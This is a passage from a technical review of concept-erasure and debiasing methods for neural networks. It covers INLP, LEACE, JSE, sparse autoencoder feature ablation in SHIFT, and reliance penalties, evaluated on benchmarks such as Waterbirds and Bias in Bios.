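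The proof concerns probes that maximise the *margin*, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest example. Logistic regression tends towards the same solution when a straight boundary can separate the classes. In a small example of the effect, each image has a background value, positive for water, and a bird value, positive for waterbirds.

| Image | Background value | Bird value |
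|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 1 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −1 |
| Landbird on water | 3 | −1 |
| Waterbird on land | −3 | 1 |

A probe that uses only the background classifies all four images correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights background and bird equally also does, with a margin of 1.41. Including the bird moves the two images closest to the boundary farther from it, so training favors the mixed probe.

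INLP then projects out the mixed direction. This replaces the bird value with half the difference between bird and background, which is 0 for the two usual pairings, −2 for the landbird on water and 2 for the waterbird on land. A frozen classifier that had used only the bird can no longer tell the usual pairings apart, and its output now depends on the background. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds cannot undo this mixing, and that enough rounds can destroy all the information in the layer.

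To test this, they ran INLP on text classifiers that did not use the concept, so a correct edit should have changed nothing. In one test, the classifier detected whether a sentence contained a number word such as "fifteen", and INLP was used to remove sentence length. Accuracy eventually fell to 50%, no better than guessing, at every correlation between length and label they tried, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. Stopping early did not solve the problem. When length and label agreed in 80% of sentences, the classifier was already more sensitive to length than before the edit by the time accuracy began to drop, with a change in length moving the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

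The pattern was similar on real text. In one task, the classifier had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to erase was the presence of negation words. At every nonzero strength of correlation, INLP reduced the classifier to guessing. So a drop in accuracy after erasure is poor evidence that a model relied on the erased concept.

Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial removal, which trains the network so that a probe for the concept fails. It reduced but did not eliminate reliance on negation words in the contradiction task, and it brought no significant reduction on three other datasets. The probe's accuracy fell only to the level achievable from the label alone, because the concept can be predicted from any representation that encodes the label.

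### Why LEACE can reverse the shortcut

LEACE trains no probe, but the correlation affects it too. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the images with water show waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of the images with land. A linear probe could therefore predict the background from a layer that encoded only the bird. LEACE guarantees that no linear probe can do this, so it would have to alter even such a layer.

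Suppose bird and background each have a value of 1 or −1 and agree in 90% of images, with equal numbers of each kind of bird. The bird value then averages 0.8 on water and −0.8 on land, so the difference of means points along 0.8 for the bird and 1 for the background. After erasure, a linear classifier can use only weighted sums that are zero along that direction. If it gives the bird a weight of 1, it must give the background a weight of −0.8:

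score = bird − 0.8 × background

A waterbird on water scores 0.2 and a waterbird on land scores 1.8. Both scores are on the correct side of zero, but the usual pairing, a waterbird on water, is now harder to classify, and a little noise will cause errors there. The classifier has reversed the shortcut and treats water as a sign of a landbird.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduce SPLICE in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. SPLICE removes the same direction as LEACE but preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. They also prove that all projections that remove the same direction lead to identical predictions if the final linear layer is retrained without a penalty on its weights. SPLICE can therefore give different predictions from LEACE, and so improve on it, only when the final layer stays frozen or is trained with such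 a penalty.

The result after retraining depends on which direction the eraser removes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* considers applying the constraint separately within each value of the task label. In the example above, waterbirds on water differ from waterbirds on land only along the background direction, so removing that direction would leave the information about the bird intact. The comparison needs labelled examples of every group, including the rare ones.

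### Estimating the core and shortcut subspaces together

*Joint subspace estimation* (JSE) is meant to find a better direction by modelling the core feature as well. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) trains two probes at once, one for the bird and one for the background, and requires their weights to be at right angles. The bird probe uses the directions that best predict the bird, which makes the background probe less likely to use them.

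JSE repeats the search because each concept may occupy several directions. It removes a background direction only if that direction predicts the background better than always guessing the more common background, and better than it predicts the bird. INLP has no equivalent of the second test, so it can keep removing directions that mostly describe the bird.

The comparison on Waterbirds used custom training sets, in which the usual pairings made up between 50% and 90% of images. At 50%, all methods had a worst-group accuracy between 87.3% and 87.6%. The table gives the results at 90%. Each cell in the middle columns has one figure for each kind of bird, in the same order.

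| Method | Birds on their usual background | Birds on the other background | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.4%, 92.0% | 77.5%, 72.9% | 72.4% |
| INLP | 71.8%, 79.7% | 89.8%, 92.7% | 71.8% |
| LEACE | 61.1%, 78.6% | 91.1%, 95.4% | 61.1% |
| JSE | 91.9%, 88.8% | 89.6%, 89.6% | 87.8% |

INLP and LEACE reversed the shortcut. Both made the network better on the rare pairings and much worse on the common ones, and LEACE's worst-group accuracy was 11 points below the unedited network's. The harm grew with the correlation, as expected from the argument. LEACE's worst-group accuracy was 86.2% when the usual pairings made up 60% of the training images, 81.0% at 70% and 73.7% at 80%. Maps of the image regions behind each prediction also show the reversal. In one example, after INLP, the network used a water background as evidence for "landbird".

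JSE avoided most of this damage. On CelebA's hair-colour task, its worst-group accuracy at 90% was 74.4%, compared with 59.6% for LEACE and 55.3% for standard training. LEACE did better on the contradiction task, where the shortcut was an added "!!", scoring 67.6% to JSE's 63.4%. Holstege and colleagues suspect that training had made the two concepts overlap in the language model.

That explanation points to JSE's main assumption, that the core and shortcut directions are at right angles. In a simulation where the angle was 75 degrees, a cosine of 0.26, JSE lost a little accuracy but still beat the other erasers. That overlap is mild compared with a cosine of 0.8. JSE also needs a background label for every training image, as GroupDRO does. The JSE paper describes the method as competitive with GroupDRO and JTT, not better.

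### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent methods look for the shortcut without using background labels. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits CLIP's image representations into learned concepts, uses text descriptions to identify the background concepts, and rebuilds the representations without them. This raised CLIP's zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. Using text to choose the concepts avoids Kumar's problem of fitting a probe to biased data, although Kim's CBM results suggest that CLIP has its own biases.

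Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, infer the groups from the activations. If the background dominates, the activations for a waterbird on land will be closer to the landbird average than to the waterbird average. Their method treats such images as the minority group and estimates what the class average would be if both groups were equally large. It then rescales each activation to bring images closer to that average, which shrinks the activations that mostly encode the background. Finally, it trains a new classifier on balanced samples.

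Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.1%, compared with 72.6% for standard training and 91.4% for GroupDRO. Removal accounts for only part of the gain. In a separate comparison, rescaling alone gave 87.9%, balanced sampling alone 86.9%, and the two together 91.4%. Li and colleagues also learned the rescaling on the validation images, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. That balance may have helped, as it does in last-layer retraining. The method depends on the shortcut being strong enough to pull the minority images away from their class, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work on weaker shortcuts.

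*Whitening* rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction, without removing any direction. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show why this can help in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. A penalty on large weights makes a classifier rely more on features that vary a lot, because a small weight on such a feature has a large effect. If the background varies more than the bird, the penalty makes the classifier rely more on the background, and whitening removes this effect.

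In their simulation, the shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of the training data and had five times the scale of the core feature. Putting these settings into their formula for very large datasets gives the core feature about 46 times as much influence as the shortcut after whitening. They also report better robustness on standard benchmarks, including when they combined whitening with DFR. But the simulated core feature had almost no noise, so it predicted the label better than the shortcut did. Whitening would not protect against the shortcut in a case like Lin's coloured digits, where the shortcut can be the better predictor.

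A spurious correlation is hardest to remove when the training set has no exceptions to it. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses linear structure in models trained on images and text to learn representations that do not change with the background. Its worst-group accuracy stayed above 90% when every training bird appeared on its usual background, nearly the same as when 95% did. The method also beat a control trained on the same amount of data, so extra data alone does not explain the result. JSE and within-class erasure could not work on that training set because they need images of birds on unusual backgrounds.

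### Spurious features that the task needs

All of these methods assume that a good classifier could do without the shortcut. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that this is often false for text. They distinguish *irrelevant* features, such as a director's name in a film review, from *necessary* ones, such as the word "not". Replacing the name doesn't change the correct label, but removing "not" can. Both kinds can be spurious in their sense, because neither determines the label on its own.

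Word overlap is another necessary feature. "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor", and the sentences share most of their words. If "guard" replaces "doctor" in the second sentence, the implication no longer holds. A model should therefore detect the overlap, but it should also detect who paid whom, since "The doctor paid the actor" has the same words as "The actor paid the doctor" but does not follow from the first sentence.

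This makes reliance harder to measure. Joshi and colleagues tested a language model on sentence pairs with high overlap where the second sentence did not follow from the first. The model was right on 93.6% of such pairs from its usual dataset but only 56.2% of those from a test set that used grammar rare in training. The lower score may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

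They also found that removing a necessary feature from a model's representation significantly hurt its performance. Even a perfect eraser would have this effect. If it removed all trace of negation, the final layer would receive the same input for "the price will grow" and "the price will not grow", so it could not label both correctly, whatever its weights.

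## Switching off sparse autoencoder features

INLP, LEACE and JSE can remove a concept only if someone has already thought of it and labelled examples of it. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) first splits a layer's activations into thousands of learned features without using any labels. A person then looks through the features a classifier relies on and switches off those unrelated to the task. Most of the evidence comes from language models, but the same approach could be used to switch off a feature for chest drains, or other internal parts such as attention heads, in a model that reads X-rays.

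### Splitting activations into features

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form. With h for the layer's activations, it is:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder computes one number zⱼ for each feature, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each zⱼ by that feature's direction dⱼ, which is a column of W_dec, and adds everything up to rebuild the activations. Training minimises

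‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the feature values, so most of them are zero on any given input.

*Ablating* feature j means setting zⱼ to zero, which subtracts zⱼdⱼ from the activations. Researchers usually add back the reconstruction error h − ĥ so that the edit changes nothing else.

Switching off an SAE feature can disturb other concepts less than projecting out a direction does. In the earlier example, "water" lies along v = (1, 0) and "webbed feet" along u = (0.8, 0.6). An image with both has activations (1.8, 0.6), and projecting out v weakens the signal for webbed feet to (0, 0.6). An SAE could learn u and v as two separate features, with encoder weights of (1, −1.33) for water. Those weights give 1 for water and 0 for webbed feet, so ablating the water feature subtracts exactly v and leaves (0.8, 0.6)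 intact. On an image without water, the ablation changes nothing. Samanta's limit on exact separation applies only to linear maps, and an SAE can partly avoid it because a threshold in the encoder can stop small amounts of noise from activating a feature.

All of this assumes that the SAE learns the two features separately, but the sparsity penalty can discourage that. If decoder directions have length 1, the penalty for representing this image is 1 + 1 = 2 with two features and 1.90 with a single feature for "webbed feet on water". The penalty therefore favors merging the features if the SAE is trained only on images where they nearly always occur together. Training it on broad, general data makes merging less likely.

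### The SHIFT procedure

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced SHIFT, a debiasing method based on this kind of ablation. They tested it on telling professors from nurses in Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

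1. **Train.** They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They also had SAEs for several points in every layer of that model, trained on general text.
2. **Rank.** For each feature, they estimated how much the classifier's error on the training biographies would change if the feature were zero. Ablating thousands of features one by one would be slow, so they approximated the change from the error's gradient at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero. This left 67 features with a sizeable effect.
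3. **Judge.** A person looked at the texts that activated each feature most and at the words whose probabilities changed most when it was ablated. Fifty-five of the 67 seemed irrelevant to profession. Some of them, for example, promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.
4. **Ablate.** They set those 55 features to zero.
5. **Retrain (optional).** They trained the classifier further on the same biased biographies.

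The person never saw a biography of a female professor or a male nurse and did not need to know in advance that gender was the problem. Lin's result on ambiguous data still holds, because the judgment that gender is irrelevant to profession came from the person, not the data.

In the table, "gender accuracy" is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender when "professor" counts as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignored gender would score 50%.

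| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Ablating 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Ablating 55 SAE features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
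| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Since the four groups are equally large, the first row implies that the original classifier was right on about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but on about 24% of female professors and male nurses. SHIFT with retraining nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. *Concept bottleneck probing*, which predicts the profession only from how similar a biography's representation is to a list of concepts, did much better than the original classifier but not as well as SHIFT.

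The two rows with gender labels use information that SHIFT does without. They ablate whichever 55 units contribute most to gender accuracy on the balanced data. Even with this help, editing individual neurons worked poorly, and Marks and colleagues gave up on having a person judge neurons because almost none were interpretable. For SAE features, the person's choices gave the same profession accuracy as the labels. (The 62.9% in that row looks like an error. With four equal groups, the row's other two figures would then put one group above 100%.)

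Retraining also went better than it did for Enouen and Galhotra, whose retrained bottleneck replaced "lake" with "water". Gender still predicted the label perfectly in the biographies used for retraining, yet worst-group accuracy rose by 13 points. The ablation must therefore have removed most of the information the classifier could use to infer gender.

### A few words carry the gender cue

One reason may be that gender is unusually easy to remove from these biographies. A blog post from early 2025, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, tested this by splitting the 55 features into two sets. Ten come from the SAE immediately after the embedding layer, where the model has looked up each word but not yet combined it with its context. The other 45 come from later in the network.

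| Edit | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate all 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Ablate only the 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Ablate only the other 45 features | 84% | 58.5% |
| Delete gendered words and train a new classifier | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Ten features that mostly respond to individual words achieved nearly the whole effect. The last row shows the post's result without an SAE, from a classifier trained on the first layer of the same language model after pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" were deleted from the biased biographies. It did as well as SHIFT with retraining. On the fourth layer, which Marks and colleagues had used, deleting words gave only 86.5%, so this simple method needed a better choice of layer to match SHIFT with retraining.

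A reply to the post accepts the criticism. It says the experiment did not show that SHIFT beats simpler methods, but did show that ablation can remove a cue thoroughly enough for a classifier to stop using it, which was not obvious beforehand. The commenter also worries that SHIFT may have worked only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail wherever deleting words fails. The 45 later features are only weak evidence against this. SHIFT still has the advantage that it can reveal a shortcut nobody has noticed, whereas a person has to know about gender before deleting "she".

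Waterbirds has a similar weakness as a test, because replacing an image's background is as easy as deleting pronouns from text. SAE features would be most useful for shortcuts that can't be removed from the input.

### The spurious correlation removal score

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into a score for comparing SAEs, and SAEBench later adopted it as *spurious correlation removal* (SCR):

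S = (A_ablated − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

All three accuracies are for the intended label on balanced data. A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy, A_ablated is its accuracy after the ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. Putting in the figures for SHIFT without retraining gives

S = (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 26.6 / 31.1 = 0.86

so the ablation recovered 86% of the lost accuracy. The neuron edit scores 0.44. Because the formula uses average accuracy, it can hide a weak group. After SHIFT, three of the four groups averaged about 93% while the fourth was at 76%.

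The benchmark scores each feature by multiplying how strongly its direction pushes a probe towards "female" by how much more active it is in women's biographies than in men's. A feature for commas, which is equally active in both, scores zero. The software then ablates a fixed number of the top-scoring features and tests the biased classifier without retraining it, as *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes. This is fast but requires gender labels. The benchmark result therefore measures whether an SAE has isolated gender in a few features, not whether a person would have found them.

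### A language model as the judge

The 2024 version of the score also had an option closer to the original SHIFT, in which the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the person. For each feature, the model received the five texts that activated the feature most and the five words the feature promoted most. It then rated from 0 to 4 how closely the feature related to gender and to profession.

Karvonen and colleagues refined the instructions using 60 features they had rated by hand. Agreement between their ratings and the model's, measured by Cohen's κ, was then 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model tended to give a rating of 0 to features that were related to the concept. If the model misses a feature's link to profession, SHIFT will delete a useful feature.

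These mistakes had little effect on the comparison between SAEs. Scores with and without the model's filter had a correlation of 0.81. That is good enough for ranking SAEs on a task where the shortcut is known, but weaker evidence that the model could identify an unknown shortcut by itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, and current models may judge features better.

### What the benchmark found, and whether to trust it

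In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. On Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together in a hierarchy, removed the gender cue best. With most other designs, larger dictionaries did worse, even when the researchers allowed more ablations.

The likely reasons are two known problems with SAEs. In *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary breaks one concept into many narrower ones. In *feature absorption*, a specific feature fires instead of a general one on some inputs where both apply. A feature for "starts with S" might fire on 95% of such words and miss the rest because other features cover them. A feature labelled "female" could have similar gaps, and ablating it would leave the cue in place in those cases.

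In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) trained SAEs with each feature's encoder weights tied to its decoder direction. On Pythia-160M, these SAEs had higher removal scores than standard ones at every level of sparsity. On Gemma, they did slightly worse when few features were active and better when many were.

However, Chanin (2026) advises against using the score at all in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* When the test was repeated on the same SAE with different random seeds, the scores varied so much that small differences between two SAEs could not be distinguished from noise. This applied to differences below 0.03 when the test ablated ten features and below 0.09 when it ablated 500. With ten features ablated, the score also fell during training for two of four SAEs, although the 2024 paper had found that scores rose with training on average.

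Chanin then built artificial activations from 16,384 known features to measure how well each SAE had recovered them. An SAE constructed to be perfect ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The correlation between an SAE's removal score and its true quality was 0.65 with ten ablated features, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500, so with many ablations the better SAEs tended to score worse.

These results undermine the rankings of SAE designs, including the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs. They have less bearing on SHIFT itself, because an edited classifier's accuracy on balanced data is a direct measurement regardless of the SAE's quality.

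### Single features in an aircraft classifier

Image models provide a harder test of whether one feature corresponds to one cue. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a classifier to recognise 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy, then trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the classifier's last feature layer. Sharma picked eight features that seemed to represent recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, Sharma took the 50 image patches that activated it most and compared two ways of removing the feature.

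| Intervention | Average drop in the correct class's score | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random region of the same size | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Ablate the feature everywhere in the image | 0.10 | 0% |

The features pointed to regions that mattered, but switching off any one of them barely affected the classifier. According to Sharma, this is because the evidence for an aircraft type is spread over many features and places. The features were also less specific than their names. One that mostly responded to rear landing gear also responded to engines, and the 50 patches that activated it most strongly all came from Boeing 737s.

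The comparison is uneven because blurring up to nine of the image's 49 patches destroys everything in them, including information that other features represent. Sharma also studied only eight hand-picked features of one SAE, which represented parts of the aircraft rather than shortcuts. Still, the result suggests that removing a single "forest" feature may not fix a bird classifier. If the prediction does not change, the model may be ignoring the forest, or it may still be detecting the forest through other features. SHIFT avoided this problem by ablating 55 features together.

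### Edits that depend on one dictionary

The features a person can review also depend on chance, because two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn different dictionaries. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether an edit made with one SAE can be repeated with another. He trained five SAEs in each of three settings, using the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. To find each sampled feature's counterpart in every other SAE, he paired the two SAEs' features one-to-one so that their directions matched as closely as possible overall.

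Li then ablated the two matched features separately. If δ is the change in the model's output from ablating the first feature and δ′ the change from ablating its match, the error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over the test images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, meaning that the two effects differ by no more than half the size of the first.

| Model and layer | Features per SAE | Matched pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other SAEs |
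|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 11.9% | 7.8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41.3% | 33.0% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 69.9% | 57.5% |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches, so the passing pairs are not due to chance. But a close match in direction was not enough to pass, since 208 of the 512 pairs with similar encoder weights and decoder directions failed in the first setting.

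The reason is that two features can add the same direction to different parts of the image. At the layer where the edit takes place, the error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures how closely their activity agrees across image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Two equally strong features with c = 0.95 and ρ = 0.8 have an error of 2 − 1.52 = 0.48 and fail by this measure. If ρ rises to 0.95, the error falls to 0.20. This quick check disagreed with the full test on only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, so it could screen most matches cheaply.

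Feature splitting does not explain most of the failures. Li also tried to reproduce each ablation with a weighted combination of all the second SAE's features, which raised the pass rates by only about two percentage points.

An edit that works on a fixed model with a fixed SAE will keep working, even if another SAE would have learned different features. If someone replaces the SAE or retrains the model, a list such as "ablate features 12, 407 and 3,310" is no longer valid. Matching the old features to new ones by direction will often give a different edit, so a person has to review the features again. Reviewing a second SAE's features would also help check the first, since a shortcut that appears in only one SAE may be an artefact of it. Li tested features one at a time in models with no classifier attached, and whole groups of features may be more stable. He cites earlier work in which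 the space spanned by several features recurred across seeds when the individual features did not.

Brzozowski and Chung's method makes SAEs trained from different seeds more alike, but they measured the similarity only by comparing decoder directions, which Li found insufficient.

A dictionary can also lack the features an edit needs. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) repeated the biographies experiment with SAEs trained further on text resembling biographies. Worst-group accuracy without retraining the classifier was 88.5%, compared with 76.0% for the general SAEs. Part of that gain may come from how the features were chosen. Muhamed, Diab and Smith used gender labels to choose them, while the 76.0% is identical to Marks's result with features chosen by a human judge.

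In a cleaner second comparison, Muhamed and colleagues kept only 4,096 of each general SAE's 32,768 features, and worst-group accuracy after the ablation fell to 48.6%. Retraining the classifier had restored accuracy with the original SHIFT, but here it raised accuracy only to 57.1%. Anything the smaller dictionary fails to represent ends up in the reconstruction error, which SHIFT leaves in place. The retrained classifier could probably still get gender information from that error, and a person reviewing the remaining features would not have seen it.

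## Penalising reliance on a concept during training

A *reliance penalty* trains a model not to use a concept but leaves the concept in the layer, whereas erasing a direction or switching off a feature changes what the layer contains. For example, a bird classifier can still detect a lake, but the training loss increases whenever the lake changes the classifier's output. A person has to specify what the output should not depend on, but doesn't have to find every internal trace of the shortcut.

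### Right for the right reasons

An early version of this idea worked on pixels. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a mask for each training image that marks the pixels the model should ignore. If A_nd is 1 where the mask covers pixel d of image n, and 0 elsewhere, training minimises

label error + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

where ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class k. The derivative in the middle term is the *input gradient*, which measures how fast the log probabilities change as pixel d gets brighter. The last term is the usual penalty on large weights.

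One test used handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained without the penalty scored 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. Marking the squares as irrelevant closed the gap.

Choosing λ₁ is difficult because the validation images usually contain the same shortcut as the training images, so validation accuracy doesn't show whether the penalty is working. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the label error and the penalty are about equally large. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten did little harm, but a much larger λ₁ reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

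They also tried the method without masks. They trained a model, marked the pixels it relied on most, trained a second model to avoid those pixels, and so on. A person can then pick the model that relies on the right things. On the digits with grey squares, the second model matched the accuracy on ordinary digits, but by the last round some models had started to use the squares again.

Pixel penalties have two weaknesses. An input gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change, and it can be close to zero for an image that the model classifies confidently, even if replacing the background would change the prediction. The penalties also need a mask that marks where the shortcut is, which is hard to draw for something like gender in a portrait.

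Later methods of this kind brought only modest gains on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears on its usual background. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) lists published worst-group accuracies of 37.9% for standard training, 56.1% for the best version of EPG, which penalises evidence from outside a box around the bird, and 56.7% for GALS, which uses language to guide the network's attention.

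### A penalty on a concept direction

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, apply the penalty to a concept direction inside the network. They split the network at a chosen layer. The encoder produces the activations z, and the readout s turns them into a score, such as the score for "waterbird". If v is a concept direction of length 1, training minimises

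task loss + λ · E[ν(z, v)²]

where E is the average over examples and ν measures how much the score depends on the concept. The paper gives seven versions of ν, including these three.

| Version | ν(z, v) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∇s(z)·v | The effect of a tiny step along v |
| Gradient × input | (∇s(z)·v)(z·v) | The same effect, multiplied by the image's own position along v |
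| Shuffle | s(z_swap) − s(z) | The effect of giving the image another image's position along v |

Shuffle resembles Alavi's background swap, except that it swaps activations instead of scenery. It also tests a realistic change instead of a tiny one.

For a linear readout, s(z) = w·z + b, all three versions lead to the same condition. The gradient of s is w everywhere, so the penalties become:

- Gradient: (w·v)²
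- Gradient × input: (w·v)² × E[(z·v)²]
- Shuffle: (w·v)² × 2Var(z·v)

As long as the activations vary along v, the factors multiplying (w·v)² are positive, so each penalty is zero exactly when w·v = 0. Moving along the concept direction then leaves the score unchanged. Fel and colleagues also prove that if some of the best readouts for the task meet this condition, training with any positive λ leads to one of them.

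The gradient penalty distinguishes between readouts that fit the training labels equally well. Suppose bird and background each have a value of 1 or −1 and always agree in training. Three readouts with weights on background and bird of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0 and 1 will then match each other's scores on every training image. Their gradient penalties are 1, 0.25 and 0, so only the readout that ignores the background is not penalised.

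On a frozen encoder, however, a linear readout trained with the penalty is no more accurate than one trained after projecting out v, because when w·v = 0 the readout gives the same scores before and after the projection. Both methods also prevent the readout from using the part of a core feature that lies along v. A trainable encoder could in principle move the core and shortcut directions apart.

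### Waterbirds with no exceptions in training

Fel and colleagues built their own version of Waterbirds from the same two image collections. Its 2,066 training birds all appear on their usual background. The validation and test sets each contain 256 other birds, half of them waterbirds, and show every bird on both backgrounds. Each test group therefore has 128 images, so a single image changes a group's accuracy by 0.8 points.

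To find the background direction, they used 128 images showing 64 birds, each once on land and once on water. They subtracted the activations of each land image from those of the matching water image, averaged the differences, and scaled the result to length 1. This step needs no bird labels. Because both images in a pair show the same bird, the subtraction largely cancels the bird's contribution, which avoids the mixing of bird and background that Kumar and colleagues found in probes.

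With DINOv2 frozen, all seven penalties gave a worst-group accuracy above 95% with a linear readout and above 94% with a small nonlinear network. Projection, LEACE and INLP did about as well, as expected from the argument about linear readouts. LEACE and INLP had reversed the shortcut in the comparison by Holstege and colleagues, where bird and background were correlated. The two methods probably did better here because the background was estimated from balanced data.

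In the harder test, Fel and colleagues trained all of DINOv2 together with the nonlinear readout. They re-estimated the background direction from the same pairs every 100 training steps and averaged the results over three runs.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 51.6% |
| Penalties at the last layer | 93% to 97.7% |
| Penalties at an intermediate layer (block 9) | 85.9% (gradient × input) to 93.8% (shuffle) |

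All the penalties produced these large gains, but they differed more in their effect on background information at the last layer. After training with the gradient penalty, the original background direction still separated land from water almost perfectly, while the most accurate penalties brought that direction's AUROC close to chance.

### Simpler uses of paired images

The training set has no exceptions to the correlation, but one image in each pair is an exception because it shows a bird on the wrong background. Anyone who knows the kind of bird could train on those images directly. Fel and colleagues compare their penalties with standard training, training on balanced data, and erasure, but not with training on the paired images, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires a concept direction.

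The closest comparison is *invariance pair guidance*, a method by Surner and colleagues that also starts from pairs that show the same bird on two backgrounds. For each pair, it compares how much every feature in the last layer contributes to each class score. One training step makes the two sets of contributions more alike while keeping different classes apart, and a second step reduces the ordinary label error. If too many pairs still get two different predictions, the method makes the second step smaller.

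| Number of pairs | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 37.9% |
| 40 | 83.9% |
| 124 | 86.3% |
| 388 | 86.9% |
| 1,208 | 87.0% |

Surner and colleagues gained 46 points with 40 pairs, about the same as the 41 to 46 points Fel and colleagues gained with 64. Surner and colleagues' final accuracy was lower, but they used an older network, a ResNet-50, which also did worse under standard training. The results therefore do not show that penalising a direction works better than matching the pairs themselves.

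Last-layer retraining with DFR would be simpler still. If half of the 64 birds were waterbirds, the 128 images would form a small set with four equal groups, as DFR needs. Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks trained with a perfect correlation still encoded the bird well, so this could plausibly work. However, DFR would have very few images to fit its weights on.

Someone who can swap the backgrounds of 64 bird images can also do it for the whole training set. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a system that learns to separate birds from backgrounds using 287 masks, which one person labelled by hand in a little over four hours. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that segmentation could deal with the Waterbirds shortcut, and they treat the dataset as a controlled test.

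A concept direction should be more useful where the shortcut is hard to edit out of an image, but that also makes it hard to create pairs of images that differ only in the shortcut. For CelebA, Surner and colleagues used an image generator to change the apparent gender in portraits while keeping the hair colour. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7%, below the published 81.1% for JTT and 88.9% for GroupDRO. They attribute the shortfall partly to edits that changed more than gender. A direction estimated from these pairs would also include any other change that the generator made consistently. In their chest X-ray experiment, Fel and colleagues did not use edited pairs and instead compared patients who had drains with other patients who did not.

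### Three ways the background escaped a constraint

Constraining one direction during training can move the concept to another direction, remove it from the layer, or leave it in a form that linear probes cannot detect. Training new probes on the finished model distinguishes these cases.

| What happened to the background | Original direction | New linear probe | New nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
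| Moved to another direction | Weak or useless | Works | Works |
| Disappeared from the layer | Useless | Fails | Fails |
| Survived in nonlinear form | Useless | Close to chance | Works |

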